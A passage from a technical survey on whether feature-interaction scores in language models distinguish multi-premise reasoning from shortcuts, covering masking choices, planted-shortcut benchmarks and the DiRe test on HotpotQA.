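Ren and colleagues checked the theorem's conditions on 1,000 sentences with three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using ten words per sentence as features. Monotonicity held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. On average, the models had about 30 to 50 sizeable interactions per sentence, out of 1,024 possible. Sentences that violated monotonicity had more, about 43 to 80, but this is still a small share of 1,024, so sparsity can occur even when the theorem's conditions don't hold.

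The measured values of *p* were around 0.9 to 1.5. If a model simply adds up the effects of its features, *ū*(*m*) is proportional to *m* and *p* is 1. Model 3 in the Lund example does this, and its average rise is 3.5 for one premise and 7 for both. Model 1, which combines the premises, has an average rise of only 0.75 for one premise and 7 for both, so *p* would have to be at least 3.2. No value of *p* satisfies the condition in the idealised three-premise case, because the score does not rise until the third premise is present. The theorem's conditions therefore fit ordinary sentences, where the average response is close to additive, much better than prompts that require several premises at once.

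Reasoning can still produce a sparse list of interactions. The three-premise case has only one. But a model that relies on one telltale word also has only one, so a short list is not evidence of reasoning rather than a shortcut.

A long list of interactions doesn't count against reasoning either. Ren and colleagues discuss tasks that depend on parity (whether a count is odd or even). Suppose the output is +1 when an odd number of features is present and −1 otherwise. An interaction of *k* features then has a size of 2^*k*, so all 1,024 interactions among ten features are nonzero and the largest is 1,024. A model could get every answer right by counting carefully and still have a long list of interactions.

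### Recurrence across models

Transfer between networks is better evidence, because noise should not recur in a second network. Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks trained for the same task and measured the share of one network's sizeable interactions that also appeared in the other. The share was about 0.5 when they included weaker interactions and 0.95 when they kept only the strongest. For randomly chosen sets, it was usually below 0.05. These networks classified tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, so the result may not extend to language models.

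*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* supplies the comparison for language models. Among the stronger ones, open models of roughly 8 to 14 billion parameters, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. The measure is the average over prompts of

|shared effects| / (|shared effects| + |other effects|),

where each term is a net sum. Thirty unshared interactions of +0.5 and thirty of −0.5 would therefore count as zero. By number, the picture is quite different: a model had 2 to 22 shared interactions per prediction and 58 to 78 that the other model lacked.

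The sample was also small, with 20 prompts from each of two datasets. The experimenters chose a target word that both models in a pair ranked highly, which probably raised the agreement. The shared interactions tended to involve few words. Two premises that a model must combine usually contain several relevant words, so a word-level reasoning test may depend on the higher-order interactions that recur least. Using whole premises as features avoids this problem, but the word-level results do not show that interactions between premises also recur.

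The extraction method is another source of disagreement. Chen and colleagues analysed the same sentence with the same BERT model twice, changing only the starting values of the search for the best split into AND and OR parts. The 100 strongest interactions from the two runs overlapped by only 21%. To address this, they fit several models together with a penalty that counts mainly the strongest effect for each set of features. Once one model has a strong interaction for a set, a similar interaction in another model adds little to the penalty. This gives more stable lists, but because the penalty favours agreement, the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the models were alike to begin with.

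*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* fits each model separately and does not have this problem, though some of the differences it finds may come from unstable fits. The plain Harsanyi interaction needs no fitting, so it is the safer choice for a test with a handful of premises.

Even perfect transfer between models would not rule out shortcuts, because models trained on similar data can learn the same one. Li and Zhang gave three types of image network a task in which birds were always blue and backgrounds always red. In all three, interactions between several parts of the image became weak, as one would expect if the networks relied on colour. This is good evidence that a simple cue can suppress joint effects and that different architectures can learn the same shortcut.

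### Joint effects depend on the scale

Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are −4 with neither premise, −1 with either one and 2 with both. Each premise always adds 3, so the joint effect is 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0. The same outputs look different on other scales:

| Value function | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.36 |
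| Log-probability | −4.02 | −1.31 | −1.31 | −0.13 | −1.52 |

The same model and prompt can show a positive joint effect, a negative one, or none, depending on the value function. Log-odds are still the best default, but they can themselves create a joint effect when there are more than two possible answers.

A language model assigns each candidate answer a score, raises *e* to the power of each score, and divides by the total to get probabilities. Suppose that without premises "Sweden" scores 0, and "Norway" and "Denmark" score 3 each. Premise A lowers the score of "Norway" by 6, and premise B lowers that of "Denmark" by 6. The effects on the scores are additive, yet the log-odds of "Sweden" are −3.69 with neither premise, −3.00 with either one alone and 2.31 with both, a joint effect of 4.6. This happens because each premise makes only one rival unlikely, and "Sweden" becomes likely only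 when both rivals are unlikely.

An experimenter can check for this by comparing "Sweden" with a single rival, such as "Norway". Adding A raises the logarithm of the ratio of Sweden's probability to Norway's from −3 to 3, with or without B, so the joint effect disappears.

### Repeated premises hide or reverse the effect

If a prompt states the same decisive fact twice, the joint effect of the two statements is negative. For example, if the log-odds are −4 with neither statement and 3 with either or both, the joint effect is 3 − 3 − 3 − 4 = −7. An experimenter who expects every needed premise to interact positively could mistake this negative value for a failure to reason.

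The harder case is a repeated premise inside a real two-step inference. Suppose the prompt places the festival in Lund (A) and says twice that Lund is in Sweden (B and B′). The log-odds are 3 if A is present along with B or B′, and −4 otherwise. The Harsanyi interactions are then 7 for A and B, 7 for A and B′, and −7 for all three. An experimenter who masks the three statements in every combination can work out that the high log-odds require A and at least one copy of the repeated premise.

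An analyst who masks only A and B, and leaves B′ in the prompt, will find no joint effect. The log-odds are −4 with neither A nor B, 3 with A alone, −4 with B alone and 3 with both, so the joint effect is 3 − 3 + 4 − 4 = 0. This is a practical risk because many studies choose a few words as features and leave the rest of the text in place. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* chooses ten words per prompt. If the remaining text restates a premise, even loosely, it can make the premise look unnecessary.

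### Two cues can interact without an intermediate step

A model could follow a crude rule: when a word occurs in two sentences, answer with the country named in the second. In the Lund prompt, "Lund" occurs in both premises. If either premise is missing, there is no repetition and the log-odds stay at −4. With both present, they rise to 3. The joint effect is 3 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 7, the same as an ideal reasoner would produce. But the rule does not depend on where the festival takes place, so the model would give the same answer if the first sentence read "The festival is held in Bergen, not in Lund."

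In legal prompts, phrases can influence a model's answer without supporting it. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* describes a model that correctly chose "Assault" for Andy, who had chased someone with an axe. Part of the score for that answer came from interactions involving "with a shovel" and "death", which described what another man, Bob, had done. An interaction can show that such phrases affected the judgment, but someone who knows the law has to decide whether they should have.

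There may be no sharp boundary between pattern recognition and reasoning. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that language models can implement a range of mechanisms between the two, depending on the structure of their training data. A rule about repeated words is a poor substitute for reasoning, but a rule that also checked how the sentences relate those words would be much closer to it. The useful question is which changes to the prompt the model handles correctly.

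### Facts the model already knows

Lund is a real town, and most language models have learned in training that it is in Sweden. Such a model needs only premise A. It might give log-odds of −4 with neither premise, 2.8 with A, −3.8 with B and 3 with both, for a joint effect of 3 − 2.8 + 3.8 − 4 = 0. The model has still taken two steps, from the festival to Lund and from Lund to Sweden. The interaction is zero because masking premise B in the prompt does not remove what the model learned in training.

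Lou and colleagues avoid this by assuming, when they divide a score into memory and reasoning, that the model can answer the question only with the help of the premise. That is plausible for a question about Emily, an invented character who is a teacher's colleague, but much less so for questions about real towns or people. When the assumption is false, their method attributes to memory an answer that the model may have reached by combining remembered facts. Replacing Lund with an invented town should restore the joint effect if the model can combine the premises.

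### Masked text is unlike normal text

A heavily masked prompt is unlike almost all of a model's training data. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, warn that models may behave erratically on such input, which would make the resulting explanation unreliable. Errors in the output for the fully masked prompt do the most damage, because that output is used to calculate every interaction.

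Model 3 in the Lund table adds its premises separately and has log-odds of −4, −0.75, −0.25 and 3. If a different stand-in raised the first value to −1, perhaps because the model falls back on common country names when it has nothing to read, the joint effect would rise from 0 to 3 + 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 3. The model would then seem to combine its premises, although its behaviour on readable prompts would not have changed.

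Jumelet and Zuidema describe several alternatives to a fixed blank. An experimenter can draw replacement text at random, draw text that fits the part still visible, or average over many replacements. Text that fits keeps the prompt natural, but it can restore the missing premise. For example, if the prompt still places the festival in Lund, a likely replacement is a sentence saying that Lund is a town in Sweden. If half the replacements for B say so, model 1's average log-odds with A alone rise from −3.5 to −0.25, and the joint effect falls from 5.5 to 2.25. Random text avoids this problem but produces odd combinations.

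Another option is to swap each feature for a specific alternative. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) does this for predictive models in general, applying the Harsanyi formula with a second complete input in place of a blank one. In the Lund prompt, changing "Lund" to "Bergen" in premise A breaks the link with B and leaves two ordinary sentences. The joint effect then measures what depends on the change from Bergen to Lund, which is narrower than what depends on having the sentence.

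None of these stand-ins is correct for every purpose. A joint effect that keeps its sign under two or three of them is much more convincing than one that appears with only a single stand-in.

### Interactions carry no order

The Harsanyi formula works on sets, so the interaction of A and B is the same as that of B and A. A model might first locate the festival and then look up the town's country, or it might start with the sentence about Sweden and check whether the festival is in the town that sentence mentions. If both procedures give the same outputs on the four prompts, they have the same joint effect. Three premises have six possible orders but only one three-way interaction.

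Rearranging the sentences can show that a model is sensitive to the layout of a prompt, but it gives little evidence of the order in which the model uses the premises, which need not be the order in which it reads them. The joint effect also does not show whether the model used the bridge entity. To establish that a model used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, Lindsey and colleagues had to change the units for Texas inside the model.

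*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* acknowledges that its interactions describe the choice of one next token and may not capture multi-step reasoning. It suggests tracking how interactions change from token to token as a model writes. This would show the order in which premises begin to affect the text, but not the order of any steps the model takes before producing a single token.

### Separating patterns that look alike

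A few extra prompts resolve some of these ambiguities. Suppose the prompt says that the festival is in Ostrel, that Ostrel is in Sweden, and that Tavrok is in Norway. Both towns are invented, so the model cannot already know which country either one is in, and the prompt gives it two countries to choose from. The experimenter then changes "Ostrel" to "Tavrok" only in the sentence about the festival. A model that uses this sentence to choose between the two sentences about the towns should switch its answer from Sweden to Norway.

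A model that picks whichever country it finds would not be expected to switch. Nor would a model that uses disconnected reasoning, which means reaching an answer from separate facts without using one to select or interpret the other. A model that follows the rule about repeated words would switch correctly, however, so exposing that rule takes another prompt that keeps the words but denies the link, such as "The festival is held in Tavrok, not in Ostrel." Success on these prompts rules out only the shortcuts that would fail them, and a subtler rule might pass them all.

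The table gives illustrative log-odds of "Sweden" in the original Lund prompt. Real results will be less tidy. A shortcut that relies on two cues can produce the same values as two-step reasoning in every column.

| How the model answers | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Joint effect | Extra manipulation and expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step reasoning from both premises | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | 3 | 5.5 | Deny the link between festival and town but keep the words: "Sweden" becomes unlikely |
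| Two-cue shortcut | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | 3 | 5.5 | Deny the link but keep the words: "Sweden" stays likely |
| One-passage shortcut through B | −4 | −3.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | Add a second town and country: the model cannot use A to choose between them |
| Two-step reasoning with B known from memory | −4 | 2.8 | −3.8 | 3 | 0 | Use an invented town: A alone no longer suffices, and a positive joint effect appears |
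| Disconnected reasoning | −4 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 3 | 0 | Use two invented towns and change the one in A: the answer does not follow |
| Recall of the whole answer from memory | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3 | 0 | Invent a new festival: "Sweden" is no longer likely without the premises |

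## Tests on models whose rules or shortcuts are known

Researchers have no known correct answer against which to check a joint effect in an ordinary language model. To find out how often interaction methods are right, they test the methods on models whose rule they know, either because the task has only one rule or because they planted a cue in the training data.

### Networks trained on artificial grammars

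Jumelet and Zuidema trained small neural networks to tell valid strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones. In their simplest language, the identity rule, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket matches one closing bracket, which may be far away. All the networks classified the training and test strings with 100% accuracy.

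Perfect accuracy matters because a model may not have learned the rule that generated its data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates the two rules in tests on numerical data by analysing first the true formula and then a model fitted to it, which may contain spurious interactions of its own. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a model can score perfectly only by using the grammar, but this doesn't follow for brackets. Each corrupted string differs from a valid one by a single bracket, so a network could catch them all by counting whether each type of bracket opens as often as it closes, without matching any pair. Their results suggest that the networks did more than count, since a network that only counted would treat all closing brackets of one type alike.

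Their score, the average relative rank, measures how high a symbol's true partner ranks when a method sorts all of that symbol's interactions by size. In a string of 11 symbols, the ranks run from 0 to 10, with 10 the largest, so a partner at rank 8 scores 0.8. A score of 1 means the true partner always came first, and random values would average about 0.5. The score cannot detect false alarms because it covers only symbols that have a true partner.

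They compared seven ways of scoring pairs:

- **The Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor**, both computed exactly.
- **Group Ablation**, the change in output when a stand-in replaces both symbols.
- **Archipelago**, which first groups symbols with non-additive effects and then scores a group by the change in output when only that group is visible.
- **Three methods based on second derivatives**, which measure how far the effect of a small change to one symbol depends on the other. They are the Hessian, the Hessian multiplied by the input, and Integrated Hessians, which averages along a path from a stand-in to the real input.

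Group Ablation and Archipelago's final score do not subtract what each symbol contributes alone. For the two premises in the Lund table, both give 7 for all three models, including the two with no joint effect. A high rank for either method therefore shows that it located the right symbols, but a reasoning test must also detect whether those symbols have a joint effect.

The table gives the average relative rank for some of the stand-ins. "Valid strings" averages over stand-ins taken from random valid strings, and "type swapped" replaces each masked round bracket with a square one and vice versa. "Fitting symbols" draws stand-ins that fit the visible part of the string. The last two columns come from the test on English described below.

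| Method | Identity rule, zeros | Identity rule, valid strings | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, type swapped | Brackets, fitting symbols | English, zeros | English, random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Group Ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
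| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – | 0.58 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – | – |

The choice of stand-in often affected the score more than the choice of method. The two Shapley-based indices were barely better than chance on brackets when the stand-in was an all-zero embedding, but perfect when it was swapped brackets. Archipelago failed on the identity rule with valid strings as stand-ins but scored 1.00 with corrupted ones. That makes sense, because its score depends on the visible pair making the string valid, and the pair can't do that if the string is already valid. The plain Hessian, which needs no stand-in, scored 0.93 on the identity rule but only 0.41 on brackets.

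Swapping works so well because it produces a larger four-run difference for matching brackets than for other pairs. Suppose the output is 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise, and the rest of the string stays intact. Swapping the type of one bracket makes the string invalid, but swapping both members of a matching pair makes it valid again, so the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If the two brackets do not belong together, the string is still invalid after both are swapped, so the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

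But only someone who knows the rule would think of this swap. Symbols that fit the visible part did almost as well, but Jumelet and Zuidema could draw them properly only because their languages were small enough to list every string up to a certain length. The best choice varied even among toy languages. Using valid strings as the replacement gave the two Shapley-based indices almost perfect scores on a third language, made of palindromes, but scores of 0.92 and 0.88 on the bracket language.

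### From toy languages to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested the methods on RoBERTa, an older language model similar to BERT, after training it to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Because nobody knows which rule such a model follows, they used grammatical dependencies as a substitute, and counted a method as successful if each word interacted most with the word it depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", for example, "sugar" depends on "mixed". They kept sentences of at most 14 words so they could compute the Shapley-based indices exactly.

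The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.76. Most were clearly above chance, but the ranking of the replacements changed. Zeros, one of the worst choices for brackets, were among the best here. Group Ablation with replacements drawn without regard to the visible text fell to chance, at 0.49, although the same combination had scored 0.94 on brackets and 1.00 on palindromes. Longer sentences tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.38), and a sentence's score correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's judgment of its acceptability.

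Jumelet and Zuidema offer two explanations. Success on toy languages may not carry over to real ones, or it may carry over and RoBERTa relies less on grammatical dependencies than they expected. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two, because the English test has no known answer. They call this the attribution generalisation problem and regard it as open, but warn that dismissing small tests altogether would be premature. No published result therefore settles which stand-in to use when testing a language model's reasoning.

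Their tests also cover only pairs, and pairwise scores can mislead when an effect needs three features, as in the three-premise case. Even the sign of a score can be uninformative, as *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) shows with a three-way XOR, whose output is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4, depending only on whether the output is 1 or 0.

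Tests with larger sets of interacting inputs need a rule for what counts as finding a set. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) checks the iSHAP method on random formulas with known groups of interacting inputs. A method that finds three of four interacting inputs gets no credit for the group, though it has found half of the pairs. This stricter count is the relevant one for a test of reasoning, because the test should detect a missing premise.

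### Planted shortcuts

The cue in a planted-shortcut test is artificial, but the rest of the text is real. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out the procedure for text classifiers:

1. Choose a cue, such as an invented token that always goes with one label.
2. Insert it into copies of real examples, set their labels to match, and add them to the training data. The data grew by 20%.
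3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on examples where only the cue predicts the label. The first model should be right nearly every time and the second about half the time.
5. Have the explanation method rank the tokens of each example, and count how many of the top places go to the cue.

The fourth step is what makes the answer known. The models trained on the cue scored at least 99.7%, and the others scored 50%.

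One of the planted cues is a pure AND interaction, in which an indicator token determines the label only if a second special token is also present. Bastings and colleagues put single special tokens into ordinary examples so that neither would be informative alone. Methods that had found simple cues often missed this one. When applied to BERT on a set of toxic comments, LIME always ranked the single-token cue first, but only 59% of its top two tokens were correct when the cue had two tokens. Ranking tokens by the size of the gradient worked much better for BERT, with 87% to 100% correct across all cues and datasets. On an older type of network, the same method found only about half of the tokens in two-token cues.

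Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings do not reveal interactions, and they did not test methods that do. Later studies have also mostly scored single features. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) checks planted cues using one SHAP value (an estimated Shapley value) per token, and *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also uses single-token scores. *XAI-Units* (2025) includes hand-built networks in which one input changes the weight of another, but its correct answer is still one number per input.

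Nobody appears to have run the full protocol with interaction scores on a language model, though it would not be hard. The two parts of the cue should have the largest joint effect of any pair in the text, and that effect should disappear in the model trained without the cue. Bastings and colleagues also planted a cue in which the order of two tokens determines the label. An interaction score should identify that pair too, but it could not show that the tokens' order was the reason for their effect.

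*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports the closest test so far, on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing text. Delaunay planted rules in 86 test cases, including AND and OR gates with two triggers. On OR gates, pairwise Shapley interactions recovered 89% to 100% of the rules when calculated from log-odds, but 57% to 82% when calculated from probabilities. Delaunay attributes the gap to the saturation of probabilities near 1. On AND gates, the two scales did about equally well. These results are good evidence that interaction scores can find simple planted rules in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and that log-odds are the safer scale when cues are redundant. However, a gate with two explicit triggers is far simpler than an inference from one passage to another.

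### False alarms and unknown cues

A method that finds every planted interaction is of little use if it also reports many that don't exist. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how often audits miss real interactions and report false ones when testing how language models treat people with several identities, such as a given gender and religion. They used real models' answers to questions about 10,000 invented people to produce 150 datasets that kept the effect of each identity but contained no interactions. Many audits flag a combination if its effect is larger than that of either identity alone. This rule wrongly flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations per dataset. Comparing each combination's effect with the sum of the separate effects wrongly flagged an average of only 0.09 per dataset.

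Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of known size. The comparison with the sum recovered 84% of them, while the common rule recovered 32%, even with an improved significance test. Their study varied identities across many prompts rather than masking parts of a single prompt, but the same mistake is possible with premises. In the Lund example, model 3 scores higher with both premises than with either one alone, but has no joint effect.

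Their additive comparison was less reliable on answers rounded to a questionnaire scale. It produced at least one false positive in 20% of the datasets, because rounding itself creates interactions. This is a reason to use exact probabilities where a model provides them.

False alarms also occur because some cues are conspicuous whether or not the model uses them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted visible tags, stripes and background blur in images. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and as normal if the figure was below 10%. They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds and a planted tag, simple gradient maps scored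 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal model, so someone comparing only the maps would have suspected the wrong model.

Adebayo and colleagues also gave 200 people various types of explanation and asked whether they would recommend the models for use. Participants who did not know what cue to look for failed to reject the defective models reliably, whichever explanation they had. Among those who knew, only participants using a method that tests for named concepts rejected the models reliably. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal cues that users do not know to look for.

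None of these image experiments used interaction scores. Such scores probably don't make unknown cues easier to find, since a reader has to spot the suspicious entry in a list of word combinations, which is longer than a list of single words. Interaction tests are more reliable when the experimenter is looking for a particular shortcut and has a comparison model without it.

### A confirmed shortcut on multi-hop questions

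Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, produced such a pair of models for HotpotQA. They trained Llama 3 8B with COCONUT, a version of continuous chain-of-thought. In this technique, a model feeds its internal state back in as the next input for a fixed number of steps, instead of writing out its intermediate steps as words.

They planted the shortcut by having GPT-4o write a long passage about each question's correct answer, without stating that it was the answer, and placing the passage before the question. A model could then learn to answer with whatever the passage was about. They trained one model with these passages and one without, and tested both on three versions of the questions.

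| Training | Passage favours the right answer | No added passage | Passage favours a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted passages | close to 100% | 13% | close to 0% |
| Without planted passages | slightly above 60% | slightly above 60% | slightly above 60% |

The last column is the most informative. When the passage pointed to a wrong answer, nearly all of the model's errors were that answer, so its output followed the cue. In the comparison model, fewer than 10% of answers went wrong in this way. The unfamiliar format could also explain part of the drop to 13%.

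Errors caused by the cue rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% from the second round on, when the internal steps began. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that continuous chain-of-thought encourages shortcuts. However, the second round also gave the model more training with the cue. Without a comparison model trained on the same passages with written reasoning throughout, the experiment cannot show which change caused the increase.

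The finding that this model relies on the passage holds even if that explanation is wrong, so the model is a good test case. An interaction method should give the planted passage a large effect of its own and find little joint effect between the facts the question is meant to combine. In the comparison model, the passage should have little effect. These are predictions, because Zhang and colleagues did not calculate interactions.

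A second experiment shows that a model can rely on such a shortcut with little loss of accuracy. The model was trained on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time, then tested on questions with evenly spread answers. Its accuracy was only slightly lower than after balanced training, but about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after balanced training.

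### Human annotation as a weaker yardstick

Most questions involve no planted rule or shortcut, so researchers often compare explanations with human judgment. The most detailed resource for interactions is SpanEx, which Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein built from 7,071 pairs of texts (*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, 2023). In each pair, one text supports, contradicts or leaves open what the other states. Three annotators linked phrases across the two texts and labelled each link, for example as a synonym or an antonym. If one text has "two women are running" and the other "two men are walking", the links between "women" and "men" and between "running" and "walking" explain the contradiction.

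The annotators knew the correct label from the start, and the guidelines prescribed which links it required. A contradiction, for instance, had to contain at least one antonym. SpanEx therefore records how people justify a given answer, which may differ from how they would reach it. They also chose different links. For the shortest phrases in everyday sentences, only one of the three annotators marked 4,046 of the links, and all three marked 831. (When all three marked the same link, they usually agreed on its type.)

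Ray Choudhury and colleagues then tested whether six BERT-family models used the same links. They removed the linked phrases and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For short phrases, the probability fell further when they removed pairs that people would consider decisive than when they removed random pairs. In all but one case, it also fell further than when they removed one annotated phrase and one random one. With longer phrases from a fact-checking dataset, removing the random choices mostly lowered it more. The models also depended more on links that all three annotators had marked.

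These removals are evidence that the phrases mattered to the models, but weaker evidence that the models connected them. Like Group Ablation, they measure the total effect of removing both phrases. Removing both would have a larger effect than removing one of them and a random phrase even if the models used the two separately.

Agreement between an explanation and the annotators is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't check the explanation against any fact about the model. Suppose a model has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever the second text contains the word "not". An explanation that links "women" to "men" would match the annotators but be wrong about the model, while a correct explanation would point to "not" and score badly. The cues that Bastings and colleagues planted are an extreme case, since no annotator would mark an invented token as a reason. The same caution applies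 when Kang and colleagues measure how often SPEX recovers the sentences that people labelled as evidence in HotpotQA. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) scores faithfulness to the model and agreement with people separately.

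## Questions whose evidence is spread over several passages

HotpotQA gives ten paragraphs with each question and marks the two that should be needed to answer it, so experimenters know which evidence to remove. Some remove whole paragraphs and check only the model's answers. Others mask single sentences or words and calculate the interactions between them.

### The DiRe test

*Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for disconnected reasoning (DiRe). In one example, the question is which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year India became independent. If no other paragraph mentions a country gaining independence, a model can answer "India" without finding out when the Cold War started.

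For a question with two supporting paragraphs, the test works as follows:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph, run the model on everything else, and record its answer and its confidence.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the second one, and do the same.
3. Keep whichever of the two answers has the higher confidence.
4. Compare this answer with the correct one.

If they match, the model can produce the answer without receiving the two paragraphs together. Three supporting facts can be divided into two groups in three ways, and the test tries all of them. One successful division is enough to count as disconnected reasoning, because a model might connect two of the facts and use the third separately.

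Because answers can also be partly right, the DiRe score for a question is the lower of two F1 scores, one for the model's normal answer and one for the answer kept in step 3. Trivedi and colleagues attribute any amount by which the normal score exceeds the DiRe score to reasoning over several facts.

They applied the test to XLNet, a language model from 2019, and to an older recurrent network, both trained on HotpotQA. XLNet scored 71.9 F1 on answers, but only 17.5 of those points remained after subtracting its DiRe score. The older network scored about 12 points lower but had roughly the same number left after the subtraction. When the models also had to identify the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was ahead by 14 points, of which only 3 came from reasoning over several facts. Most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA therefore came from better disconnected reasoning. Both models are obsolete,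 so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

A model trained on complete sets of paragraphs might do badly on incomplete ones simply because they are unfamiliar. To check this, Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test after further training on 1% and 5% of the incomplete examples, and the results barely changed. They also built a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time, so it could not connect information from different paragraphs. As expected, it scored almost the same on the test as on the original questions.

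This restricted model scored 67.4 F1 on the original questions, only 4.5 points below the full model. Since the full model lost 17.5 points in the test, it probably used both paragraphs on some questions where one would have been enough. The DiRe result therefore depends on the model as well as the questions.

### How DiRe relates to a zero interaction

DiRe uses three of the four runs needed to calculate a joint effect. Let *v* be the log-odds of the correct answer. With the eight distractors left in place, the joint effect of the supporting paragraphs is

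*v*(all) − *v*(all but the first) − *v*(all but the second) + *v*(all but both).

The basic DiRe test omits the last run. It also combines the two partial outputs by keeping the more confident answer, whereas an interaction of zero means that the two effects add.

The table uses invented log-odds to show the difference this makes. It assumes that the model gives a wrong answer with probability one half whenever the correct answer has a probability below one half.

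| How the model answers | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Joint effect | DiRe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both paragraphs | −4 | −3.5 | −3 | 3 | 5.5 | connected |
| Relies on the second | −4 | −3.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 0 | disconnected |
| Adds two separate hints | −4 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 3 | 0 | connected |
| Can use either one | −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −7 | disconnected |
| Relies on the second, but the first then adds support | −4 | −4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | disconnected |

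The two measures agree on the first two models. The third model is the one from the Lund example that treats the premises as independent evidence. It can't answer correctly from either hint alone, so DiRe counts it as connected even though its joint effect is zero. The last two models have nonzero joint effects, one negative and one positive, although each can answer correctly from a single paragraph.

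A zero interaction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for disconnected reasoning as DiRe defines it. DiRe tests whether the model can answer without being given the evidence together, while the joint effect measures how much the paragraphs' contributions depend on each other. After running DiRe, an experimenter needs only one more prompt per question to measure the joint effect as well, provided the log-odds of the correct answer are available.

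The extra run also helps with a weakness that Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has memorized one of the facts can answer without the paragraph that states it, and DiRe then counts its reasoning as disconnected even if it connected the facts properly. This matters more for current language models, whose training data usually includes a lot of Wikipedia. If the model answers correctly with both paragraphs missing, it has probably memorized the answer or can guess it. If it has memorized only one of the facts, invented names are again the better test.

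### Training models to need all the evidence

Trivedi and colleagues also changed HotpotQA to make disconnected reasoning less effective. They turned each question into three versions, one with both supporting paragraphs and two that each lacked one of them. The model had to recognise which version had enough information, and it got no credit for its answer unless it judged all three correctly. To test how well disconnected reasoning still worked, they trained XLNet specifically to exploit it. XLNet scored 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new ones.

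The new questions still leave room for shortcuts. The restricted XLNet scored 44.1 on them. It judged whether the information was sufficient by counting the paragraphs that looked relevant on their own, which doesn't require connecting them.

Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, changed the training procedure instead of the questions. Their method divides the text into one paragraph *s* and the remaining paragraphs *c*, and runs the model on three versions:

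- the original question and text, with output *Y*(*q*, *s*, *c*);
- the same paragraph with the rest replaced by text from other questions, with output *Y*(*q*, *s*, *c*\*);
- the same remaining text with *s* corrupted by changing some of its tokens, with output *Y*(*q*, *s*\*, *c*).

Training adjusts the model so that

*Y*(*q*, *s*, *c*\*) + *Y*(*q*, *s*\*, *c*) + *Y*(*q*, *s*, *c*) − *C*

predicts the correct label, where *C* is a set of learned values. The two altered versions are meant to account for whatever the model can predict from part of the text, so that the original version has to learn what depends on the whole. At test time the method uses only *Y*(*q*, *s*, *c*) − *C*.

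This resembles a joint effect, but a joint effect subtracts what each part contributes to the particular question. Guo and colleagues could not observe the quantity that should be subtracted under their theory, so they replaced it with *C*, which does not depend on the question. All three outputs also come from the same network, and nothing prevents shortcuts from affecting the third.

The results for answers were modest. The table gives F1 scores before and after the change for BERT, XLNet and two systems that represent the text as a graph, DFGN and HGN. The third column is the first minus the second, which is the part of the score that disconnected reasoning does not explain.

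| Model | Answer score | DiRe score for answers | Difference | DiRe score for supporting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 26.7 → 28.5 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
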